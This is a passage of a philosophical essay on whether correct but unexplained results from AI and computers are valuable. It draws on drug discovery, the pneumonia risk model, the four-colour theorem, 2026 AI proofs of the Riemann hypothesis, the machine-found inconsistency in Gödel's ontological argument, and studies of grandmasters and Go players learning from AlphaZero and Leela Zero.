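Neither drug is mysterious in the way lithium is. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the rentosertib trial, explains that overactive TNIK speeds up the scarring and that the drug blocks this. Perhaps nobody can follow how the AI picked TNIK, but a biologist can study what TNIK does without retracing the AI's steps. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) similarly distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI produced its output. An AI might likewise reach a philosophical argument in a way nobody can follow, and the argument could still be clear. AI's successes in drug discovery are therefore weaker evidence than ether was in 1846 that results nobody understands can be valuable.

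### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, hoping that hospitals could admit the patients in most danger and treat the others at home. One program produced readable rules, and Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how one of these rules said that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Patients with asthma had died less often than other patients because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care.

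The most accurate program was a neural network, and nobody could tell how it reached its results. It had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern, and the researchers decided it was too risky to use on patients. They might have found a way to correct the error about asthma, but they could not tell how many similar errors the network contained.

Suppose that 5 in 100 patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, that 20 in 100 would die at home, and that 10 in 100 other patients die. A program that gives patients with asthma a 5% risk matches the records exactly. It will also be right about new patients, as long as nobody uses it to decide who goes home. If hospitals use it that way and send patients with asthma home, four times as many of them will die. Testing the program on more such records would not reveal the problem.

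London thinks the program's estimates were correct, but for a different question, which was who would die given the usual care. Those estimates could help a hospital find patients who need more than that. The mistake would have been to use the program for decisions nobody had tested it on. That seems right, and a trial in which the program decided who went home would have exposed the danger. But patients might have died in that trial, and people who understood something about asthma noticed the problem without one, by reading a rule.

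Caruana and colleagues preferred a model that doctors could read and correct. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which reviews the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against all unexplained medical AI. The asthma case fits this finding, since a doctor who sees a low score for a patient with asthma can ignore it, but only because somebody already understands asthma. Doctors could not correct an AI's advice in this way if it were about a disease nobody understood.

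### Borrowing against a later explanation

In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain wrote that machine learning at its best gives "answers as succinct and impenetrable as those of a Magic 8-Ball", a fortune-telling toy, except that they seem to be consistently right. He says that people who accept these answers without looking for the theory behind them take on intellectual debt. His longer *Intellectual Debt* (2022) gives the example of aspirin, which people benefited from for most of a century before anyone explained it. He thinks this debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

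Methods that work unexplained tend to fail in unusual situations. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked unchanged, and Google's image-recognition system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. The system was very accurate on ordinary photographs, but people couldn't predict which pictures it would misclassify because they didn't know how it distinguished cats from other things.

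Two unexplained drugs that each passed their own trials may still be dangerous together. With 20 such drugs there are 190 pairs to test, and with 200 there are 19,900, not counting combinations of three or four. If researchers know that the same liver enzyme breaks down two drugs, they can guess that one will make the other build up in the blood, and test that pair first.

Even very simple rules can go wrong together. In 2011 two online booksellers were each setting the price of a biology textbook by looking at the other's price. One charged 0.9983 times what the other charged, and the other charged 1.27059 times what the first charged. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

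0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268.

The cheaper copy eventually cost more than $1.7 million. Anyone who saw both rules could have predicted this. Similarly, a fishing authority might ask one AI whether fish feel pain and another how to compare pains, and get answers its officials can't understand. Both answers might be right, but if "pain" meant something different in each, the officials could combine them into a bad policy without noticing.

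Zittrain recommends keeping a record of where people rely on answers they can't explain, so that they could concentrate on the ones that matter most. A machine-invented pizza recipe can stay unexplained forever, but a program that recommends medical treatment probably should not.

### An archive that nobody can explain

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026), Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly, perhaps with a vaccine or the structure of a protein, but never says why the answer is correct. They think people should use its answers. But nobody in that world could explain why the vaccine works, or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

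They assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their argument doesn't depend on the flaws of present systems. They argue that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world together and pass that understanding on. An archive of correct findings that no one can explain would not achieve this aim, however much knowledge people could take from it on trust.

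They call a finding "verified" when people have checked it by methods their field accepts, and "understood" when members of the field can also explain, defend and contest it. A machine-checked proof that no mathematician can follow would be verified but not understood, and so would a drug that succeeds in trials when nobody can explain why it works. Doctors could prescribe the drug at once, but papers about it would have to say that nobody understood it yet. Researchers would then try to explain the findings whose failure would do the most harm, or that many other findings depend on.

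Patients have always relied on other people's understanding. Heidari and Mohseni argue that relying on an opaque AI result is different, because when a patient trusts a pharmacologist, somebody in the community does understand, and others can question that person and hold them to account. With an opaque result, there is no such person. This seems a real difference, though patients who took lithium in 1950 were in much the same position, since nobody could then explain why it worked.

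Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for wanting people to understand. First, they think understanding is valuable for its own sake. Second, people need it to check what they rely on, since an AI that is accurate on familiar questions may fail on new ones or pursue the wrong ends, and a society can't correct what it doesn't understand. Third, people can govern themselves only if they can question an AI's results and decide together what to do with them. If people could independently confirm that an AI was reliable and shared their aims, the second reason would be weaker, but the other two would still hold.

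These reasons call for different amounts of understanding. To check a drug, it may be enough for a few specialists to understand it, and sometimes a better test might make even that unnecessary. If understanding is valuable for its own sake, the archive is disappointing even if it contains no mistakes. But it disappoints people who wanted to understand, and hardly affects a patient with scarred lungs who gets better. The paper also acknowledges that money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones. In exceptional emergencies, it would even let researchers skip the work of understanding if the people affected or their representatives decided this democratically. In practice, then, its position differs fairly little from that of someone who just wants the cure.

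Zhu and colleagues suggest that understanding also helps people form their preferences and reconsider their goals, and that it would still be useful for this even if AI checked its own work perfectly. This does not require understanding everything about a result. A patient deciding whether to take lithium needs to understand what it may do to their mood, kidneys and daily life, but can make a sensible choice without knowing how it acts on the brain.

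The archive would be much more disappointing in astronomy. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao point out in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) that prediction, explanation, control and understanding are separate goods, and that a model can predict accurately without helping anyone understand. A farmer who gets an accurate frost warning can cover the crop, but nobody can do anything similar with an accurate prediction of what a galaxy will look like in a billion years, so astronomers gain very little from one they can't understand. Some science therefore resembles much of philosophy in that its results have few uses apart from being understood.

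### How anyone would see that it worked

A trial can replace an explanation only if people can recognise success without first accepting the theory behind the treatment. Patients with psoriasis can see whether their skin has cleared, and a doctor who was wrong about how zasocitinib works could still count the patients with clear skin as accurately as the chemist who designed the drug.

It is often hard to tell whether a medicine works. A single patient with pulmonary fibrosis cannot tell whether rentosertib has slowed the disease, because they don't know how quickly they would have got worse without it. Researchers can also measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial reported in 1989, patients taking one of two such drugs died more often than patients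 taking a placebo. People could recognize this as a failure because they agreed that staying alive mattered more than having a regular heartbeat.

It is unclear what could test a philosophical answer in this way. Suppose an AI concludes, for reasons nobody can follow, that offenders deserve less blame than courts assume. A government could have 100 randomly chosen courts follow this advice and compare them with 100 others. If fewer of the offenders sentenced by the first group committed new crimes, the advice would have done some good. But this would not show that the AI was right about what offenders deserve, because a sentence can reduce crime without being deserved. No further outcome would settle the matter the way survival did in the heart trial, since people who disagree about what offenders deserve will also disagree about which outcomes are just.

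The fish trial has the same problem. Researchers might find lower levels of stress hormones in stunned fish, but someone who doubts that fish feel anything already accepts that they have stress hormones. Anyone who counts the lower levels as less pain is assuming part of the answer that the trial was supposed to test.

Philosophical answers can still fail in ways that people can see. An answer might contradict itself, or imply something about the brain that turns out to be false. Such a failure rules the answer out, but passing these tests does not show that an answer is true, just as a drug that is not poisonous may still do nothing for the patient. Many incompatible theories of free will are consistent with themselves and with everything known about the brain.

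An opaque philosophical answer could still do good, as a correct answer about fish would. But surgeons had good reason to keep using ether because they could see that it worked and would have found out quickly if it stopped. If hospitals had sent patients with asthma home, somebody would probably have noticed the extra deaths before long. Courts, however, could follow a mistaken answer about blame for fifty years and find nothing unusual in their records.

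## Machine proofs in mathematics and metaphysics

Mathematicians can notice a mistake more easily than judges can, because anyone with the right training can check a proof line by line. But some proofs are too long for anyone to check this way, and since the 1970s mathematicians have relied on computers for parts of them. As a result, they have sometimes known that a theorem was true without understanding why. These are probably the closest real cases to a correct philosophical answer that nobody can follow.

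### A theorem with too many cases to read

In October 1852, Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of England's counties and noticed that he needed only four colours to tell neighbouring counties apart. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, describes how the mathematician Augustus De Morgan was soon asked whether four colours are enough for every map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found an error. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

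Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours, because you could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour its neighbours weren't using. They showed that every map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of well over a thousand. The computer then confirmed that none of these arrangements can occur in the smallest map that needs five colours, so no map needs five colours.

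According to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, some mathematicians complained from the beginning that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem lacked structure and elegance. Others doubted whether to trust the computer. Scientific American's *The Solution of the Four-Color-Map Problem* (1977) called it "a new kind of proof", and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko agreed that it was. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), he argued that a proof had always been something a mathematician could survey, or read and check from beginning to end. Nobody had surveyed this one. People believed part of it because a machine had run a program and printed a result, which is more like a physicist's evidence than a mathematician's.

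Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. Simon's early proofs are ordinary. Later he starts writing that a proof is too long to include but he has checked it himself, at first only for dull steps with many cases, then for whole theorems. The other Martians can reconstruct some of these proofs but not all of them. They trust him anyway, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted way to justify a theorem. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was much like relying on Simon, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

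Paul Teller replied in 1980 that mathematicians need to survey a proof only in order to check it. Using a computer to check longer proofs therefore changes how they check proofs without changing their concept of proof. Teller seems right about what a proof is, but the Simon example still illustrates well what it is like to receive one, since a Martian who hears "Simon says" has a theorem but no idea why it holds.

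Doubts about the reliability of the computer proof of the four color theorem have mostly gone. In *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy recommended using the computer more. He wanted a single program and a machine-checked proof that the theorem is true if the program answers yes. Georges Gonthier achieved something close to this in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq. By then, Neil Robertson and three colleagues had found a shorter proof with 633 arrangements.

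One of those colleagues, Thomas, nevertheless wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the result was "not yet fully understood". For example, the theorem is equivalent to a statement about multiplying vectors in three-dimensional space, but checking 633 arrangements does not show why vectors are related to maps. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) found that the proof was still controversial 25 years after it appeared.

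Mathematicians could still use the theorem. In 1993 Robertson, Paul Seymour and Thomas proved a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a broader claim about colouring networks, by assuming that four colours are enough for any map. To do this, they only needed to know that Appel and Haken's result was true.

### What Thurston thought mathematicians wanted

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that he thought the four-colour controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought people wanted to understand a proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. He compared them to a new computer user who prints a table of the first 10,000 primes and then realises they have no use for it.

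Thurston had also seen that too many theorems could harm a subject. As a young man he proved a series of results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years most other people had left the field, and he heard that mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because he was leaving nothing to prove. He had written his proofs for the few readers who already thought as he did. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and many more people joined in, though he proved fewer of the theorems himself.

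Thurston's case is good evidence that correct results can leave a field worse off, even when someone understands them. It is weaker evidence that other people's lack of understanding caused the harm. Some mathematicians may have left only because they expected Thurston to solve their problem first, and an AI that explained its results very clearly might drive them away just as fast.

*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes what a reader gets from a proof beyond its conclusion. A good proof shows which steps are difficult and which are routine, so the reader can guess whether the method will work elsewhere. It is also easier to repair. One wrong sign can ruin a long calculation, but a reader who knows what the calculation was for can often fix it. Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but give the reader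 none of these benefits.

### The proofs of 2026

Matthew Braham had said that an AI's work would be worth reading if it proved the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge steered the work at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks had confirmed it too.

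A person who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read the first version and less than a month to read the second. Even after finishing, they might agree with each step without understanding the proof as a whole.

Other people could use the result immediately. In 1976 Gary Miller had described a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which is certain to be right if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Eric Bach later showed that for a number *n* it is enough to repeat a simple calculation with every whole number from 2 up to

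2(ln *n*)².

For a 100-digit number this means about 106,000 repetitions. The new proof covers the generalised form that the test needs, so a programmer can now rely on the test without having read the Lean proof. The practical gain is small, because programs already use a quicker version that almost never gives a wrong answer. But mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them are now known to hold without that assumption.

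Lean has become the usual way to establish that such results are correct. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI put its entire September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, into Lean. The papers that come with AI proofs can be much less satisfactory. In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, and posted a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written".

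The largest batch came from OpenAI on 6 October. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Those OpenAI Math Results* that it contained 722 manuscripts with 337 results on open problems, and that the average result took about three hours of computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who works on the theory of computation, called the work "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She added that "of course there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

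An independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding". The group asked the company to publish the prompts and the AI's chains of thought, which are the reasoning the model wrote down while working on the problem. These could help people understand the proof a lot better, because a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts that show why the successful one had to be so complicated.

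In the few weeks they have had with these proofs, mathematicians have learned mainly which statements are true and, for the Riemann hypothesis, that a proof can be about 220 times shorter than the first one. An earlier result gives a better idea of what may follow. Somebody at Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed but proved something else about the function the hypothesis concerns. Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied how the proof related to earlier work, while Claude and another member of staff, Eric Easley, formalized it in Lean. The company says the result extended ideas that mathematicians already had. If so, mathematicians learned that their own methods went further than they had thought, which they could not have learned from the Lean check alone.

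A formal proof can also help people learn. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, had doubts about one of his proofs and asked others to check it in Lean. A team led by Johan Commelin checked and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. They could do this because Lean immediately shows which later steps fail when somebody removes an assumption. A mathematician could explore the 76,000 lines in the same way and learn which parts of the proof depend on which others. Dellsén and colleagues would count this as understanding, even if the mathematician still couldn't explain the proof to anyone.

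STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI as much as they like, but every submission to the 2027 conference must include a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They also limited each author to five submissions, but the conference still received 1,665, about twice as many as in earlier years.

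The rule requires the person who passes on the result to understand it, but only partly tests whether they do. An author could memorize an AI's summary and recite it well on video, where nobody asks what would happen if one of the assumptions were weaker.

### An inconsistency in Gödel's argument for God

Philosophy has its own case, which is short enough to follow completely. An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists by reasoning from concepts alone. The logician Kurt Gödel worked on one for decades, and in spring 1970 he showed some notes on it to Dana Scott at Princeton. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, report that Scott soon presented a slightly different version in a seminar. Philosophers discussed the argument for the next forty years. In 2013, LEO-II, a program that searches for proofs automatically, found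 that the assumptions in Gödel's 1970 manuscript contradict each other.

Gödel starts from the idea of a positive property and calls a being God-like if it has every positive property. The contradiction needs only three of his assumptions:

- A property and its negation are never both positive.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the other one is positive too.
- Necessary existence is positive.

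It also needs two definitions. A property is an *essence* of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily", φ is an essence of *x* if and only if

∀ψ (ψ(*x*) → □∀*y* (φ(*y*) → ψ(*y*))).

A thing has *necessary existence* if, for each of its essences, there must necessarily be something that has that essence.

Most people would expect an essence of Socrates to be a property that Socrates has. Gödel's definition doesn't say so, and this is enough to produce a contradiction:

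1. Consider the property of differing from oneself. Nothing has it, and nothing could.
2. This property necessarily implies every other property, in the same way that everyone in an empty room speaks Welsh. There is nobody in the room who doesn't. So it implies every property Socrates has, which makes it an essence of Socrates. By the same reasoning, it is an essence of everything.
3. If anything had necessary existence, there would have to be something with each of its essences. One of those essences is differing from oneself, so something would have to differ from itself. That is impossible, so nothing could have necessary existence.
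4. Necessary existence is therefore another property that nothing could have, and it too implies every property, including its own negation. Gödel assumes that necessary existence is positive, so its negation must be positive as well.
5. But a property and its negation are never both positive.

Step 3 takes for granted that whatever is necessary is true. Benzmüller and Scott report that a contradiction follows even in a weaker logic that doesn't assume this. Scott's version escapes because he required a thing to have its essences:

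φ(*x*) ∧ ∀ψ (ψ(*x*) → □∀*y* (φ(*y*) → ψ(*y*))).

Nothing differs from itself, so differing from oneself is no longer an essence of anything, and step 2 fails. Another program, Nitpick, confirmed that the repaired assumptions are consistent by finding an imaginary universe, with one being in it, where they are all true.

### From the program's output to an argument

LEO-II produced a resolution proof, not those five steps. Benzmüller (2022) explains in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* that when the researchers left out Scott's extra clause, Nitpick could no longer find a universe that fitted the assumptions, so they asked LEO-II to derive a contradiction. A resolution proof breaks the assumptions into small fragments and combines them until two contradict each other. A program can check it easily, but a person sees a long list of formulas with no indication of which ones matter.

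Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016), say that understanding and verifying LEO-II's output took a lot of time. They had to rebuild it in Isabelle, a proof assistant. They also found a way to hide the technical encoding, so that the formulas looked like the ones philosophers use. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019), add that LEO-II had found the contradiction partly by blind guessing. One of its rules let it try out a ready-made property, and it tried the property of differing from oneself. Once people had picked out the claim that this property is an essence of everything, they could explain the rest in a few lines.

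Suppose philosophers had known only that Gödel's assumptions were inconsistent. That would still have been useful, because anyone who accepted all the assumptions would have learned that at least one of them was false. They would also have learned that Gödel's proof was worthless as it stood, since a contradiction implies everything, including that there is no God. But they would not have known whether the whole idea was hopeless or Gödel had just left out a few symbols.

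The readable version shows that the problem is in the definition of essence and that Scott's clause mattered, although Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel-Paleo say he had added it "for cosmetic reason". It also suggests a different repair, which Benzmüller and Scott worked out. They keep Gödel's definition of essence but change what it means for one property to imply another, so that an impossible property no longer implies everything. They mention that some of Gödel's earlier notes contain the missing clause. Nobody knows whether Gödel dropped it on purpose.

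People disagree about how important the discovery was. In *Odifreddi* (2022), an exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Benzmüller said that as far as he knew, nobody had reported the inconsistency before LEO-II. Timothy Chow agreed that this was new but called the problem "a minor, fixable bug", because people already knew that Gödel's version of the argument failed and how to correct it. Robert Adams had even noticed that a property nothing could have would be an essence of everything, and that unwelcome conclusions followed, though he did not call it an inconsistency. Chow seems right that the discovery did little damage to the argument, since nearly everyone was already discussing Scott's version. But readers need the explanation to see this, because the verdict of inconsistency sounds devastating on its own.

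### Smaller discoveries about the same argument

Computers also confirmed a problem that Jordan Howard Sobel had found in Scott's version. If its assumptions are true, then everything that is true is necessarily true, which philosophers call modal collapse. Suppose it is raining in Berlin. A God-like being then has the property of existing while it rains in Berlin. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so it necessarily implies all the being's properties, including this one. Since there is necessarily a God-like being, it is necessarily raining in Berlin. The same reasoning applies to everything anyone does, and Kirchner and colleagues remark that one might conclude there is no free will.

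C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting changed the argument to avoid this, and computers confirmed that both versions work. Anderson's version has the drawback of allowing several different God-like beings.

The experiments also led Benzmüller to a much simpler argument. It assumes that being God-like is positive, that anything a positive property implies is positive, and that differing from oneself is not positive. One property implies another if everything with the first also has the second. If nothing were God-like, being God-like would imply differing from oneself, because there would be no God-like thing to be an exception. Differing from oneself would then be positive, which contradicts the third assumption, so something is God-like.

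Because this argument is so short, it is easy to see how an atheist should respond. Given the first two assumptions, calling a property positive already implies that something has it, so someone who doubts that a God-like being exists has no reason to grant the third. People might have sensed this problem in Gödel's original argument, but its use of essences and possible worlds makes the problem much harder to see.

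Computers have helped in similar ways elsewhere in metaphysics. Kirchner and colleagues report that Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta had reconstructed Anselm's ontological argument with three premises, and that a program showed one was enough. Another study found that a paradox could return to Zalta's theory of abstract objects, and Zalta changed the theory. In each case a philosopher understood the result and used it.

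### What a proof assistant can settle

Gottfried Leibniz hoped that philosophers would one day settle their disputes by writing them in a precise language and saying "Let us calculate". In *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction*, Benzmüller (2017) thinks computers can now achieve part of this, and that they should ideally present their arguments in a form people can understand and judge.

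The hope is realistic for some questions. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) says a program can determine which assumptions an argument uses, whether they are consistent, and whether they lead to modal collapse. For example, people had argued over whether Gödel's conclusion requires a strong logic of necessity called S5. A weaker logic, KB, turns out to be enough, so a philosopher who rejects S5 needs another objection. Benzmüller also turned the steps of these arguments into a test for automatic provers, and six programs together proved 232 of the 294 theorems, each within a minute.

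If a prover fails to find a proof, the conclusion may still follow from the premises. Showing that it doesn't follow requires a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Nitpick can often find one, but the original study left ten statements undecided.

Weinberg lists similar questions that he thinks future AI will answer well, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a principle is compatible with a judgement. He suspects that most solutions philosophers offer are conditional anyway.

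A program can't tell anyone whether the premises are true. Consider this argument for the fishing authority:

1. Any animal that will give up food to avoid an electric shock feels pain.
2. Some fish will give up food to avoid an electric shock.
3. So some fish feel pain.

Lean would quickly confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the officials would learn nothing about fish from this. They need to know whether the first premise is true, which scientists and philosophers dispute.

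Journalists confused proving God's existence from Gödel's axioms with proving the axioms themselves. In *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo were careful to say that the computer proved God's existence "from Gödel's premises". But a news report reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *Two Germans with a MacBook prove that God exists* (2013) says that axioms are assumptions nobody can prove, then that they can be written as equations, "and that means they can be proven".

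People can also accept the computer proof of modal collapse and still disagree about whether the collapse is a defect. Anderson and Fitting treated it as one, but Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel may have wanted it, because he may have believed that nothing could have been otherwise. Graham Oppy has also built a parody of Gödel's argument, and *A Gödelian Ontological Argument Defended* replies that the parody can't work if a further axiom is true. A program could confirm that the reasoning in both is valid, but people would still have to decide whether the axiom is true.

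Even people who accept a proof's premises can misunderstand its terms. *Sobel on Gödel's Ontological Proof* points out that Gödel's "necessary existence" differs from the ordinary idea. Depending on what counts as a property, a lighthouse keeper who might never have been born could have necessary existence in Gödel's sense, provided that there would always have been somebody exactly like him. *Ieškant taikomosios semantikos K. Gödelio ontologiniam įrodymui* ("In search of an applied semantics for K. Gödel's ontological proof") notes that many of Gödel's formulas become meaningless when translated into ordinary language in the obvious way.

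Even in mathematics, a valid formal proof can prove the wrong statement. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao imagine an AI that wrongly allows zero and so produces a formally perfect proof that the theorem is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Any mathematician who read the formal statement would notice the mistake, because mathematicians agree on what Fermat meant. People would also notice if an AI proved that they have free will by defining "free" as "not in prison". But with a subtler definition, philosophers would disagree about whether the AI had made a mistake, much as they already disagree about free will.

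A serious difference between the Riemann hypothesis and an opaque theory of free will is how easily people can check what has been proved. Lean's library states the hypothesis in a couple of lines, using definitions that many mathematicians have read. They could therefore be sure that a 17-million-line proof proved the right thing without reading it. An AI's theory of what offenders deserve might need a definition of "deserve" that was thousands of lines long. A judge could then be certain that the theorem was true without knowing whether it was about what offenders deserve.

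## Experiments on learning from machines

A judge might still learn what the AI meant by "deserve" by studying its verdicts until they could predict new ones. Researchers have tried this kind of teaching in chess, where programs play far better than people and players can usually see from the rest of the game that a move was good. Others have tested whether people who get their answers from a chatbot understand the subject afterwards. The results are fairly encouraging for experts learning from a machine that surpasses them, but less so for most people who ask one for the answer.

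### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

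When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its neural network turns the board into a long list of numbers. One of the layers the researchers searched produces 16,384 of them. They represented a concept as another list of the same length, *v*. To score a position, they multiplied each number in *v* by the matching number in the position's list, *z*, and added the results. For example, if the lists had only three numbers, and *v* were (0, 1, 0) and *z* were (2, 5, 1), the score would be 5.

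AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one it had rejected, and looked for a *v* that scored the preferred one higher after every move *t*:

*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) > *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected).

They reversed the inequality for ideas about avoiding something, such as losing a piece. They also favoured lists of mostly zeros, because a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

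To find out which lists were useful for teaching, they collected other positions in which the same *v* separated the good continuation from the bad one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in such positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the lists.

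The remaining concepts might still have been familiar to people, so the researchers tried to rebuild each *v* from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human games. They kept a *v* only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive.

Each grandmaster first attempted 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, without any explanation in words or any hint of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

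| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The study was very small and had no human comparison group. The grandmasters may have done better partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it less likely with players who constantly look for unusual ideas. Showing random AlphaZero positions to other grandmasters would have helped to settle the question, but the researchers made that comparison only with their AI student.

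One puzzle shows what a grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it further up the board, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour is useful, though it looks like a waste of time, because Black's pawn move weakens the defences around the king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

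Someone who has followed this understands why the bishop took the longer route, at least in this one position, and can say what would change if Black replied differently. The general concept is harder to define. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common, and that their own description may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Like the chicken-sexers, the grandmasters may have learned to recognise something that nobody could define, although they could often give good reasons for a particular move once they had seen it.

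Philosophers might similarly learn an AI's new concept from examples before anyone could put it into words. But the researchers chose world champions because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn these ideas from examples alone. A club player might have needed a different kind of teaching, or might have learned nothing from the examples.

### What Go players learned, and when

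Far more people have learned from machines in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Professionals could study its moves, but they had to guess at the reasons for them. In October 2017 programmers released Leela Zero, which anyone could run at home. It displayed candidate moves, its estimated chance of winning after each, and the moves it predicted would follow.

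Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this gap of about a year and a half to study which kind of information helped. They examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. For each move, they had Leela Zero estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the estimates were 51% and 55%, the shortfall was four percentage points. The average shortfall was 3.52 points.

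The shortfall hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory. It dropped markedly after the release of Leela Zero, but only in about each player's first 50 moves. Later positions vary so much from game to game that players may have found little to learn from them.

South Korean men must do 18 to 24 months of military service, and players in the army had little access to the programs. Their moves did not improve in the same way. This supports the idea that the programs caused the improvement, but conscripts also played fewer tournaments and saw less of other professionals. Some players outside the army may have learned the new ideas from a friend who had studied with Leela Zero rather than directly from the program, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two.

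Leela Zero showed players winning percentages and a list of moves, but not why a move was good, so Shin and colleagues are generous in saying that it let players see the AI's reasoning. Players could try a different move and watch the percentages change. Doing this many times is a reasonable way to find out what a position depends on. People can do the same with a chatbot by changing one premise of an argument and asking what happens to the conclusion, but they have no winning percentage to compare with the reply.

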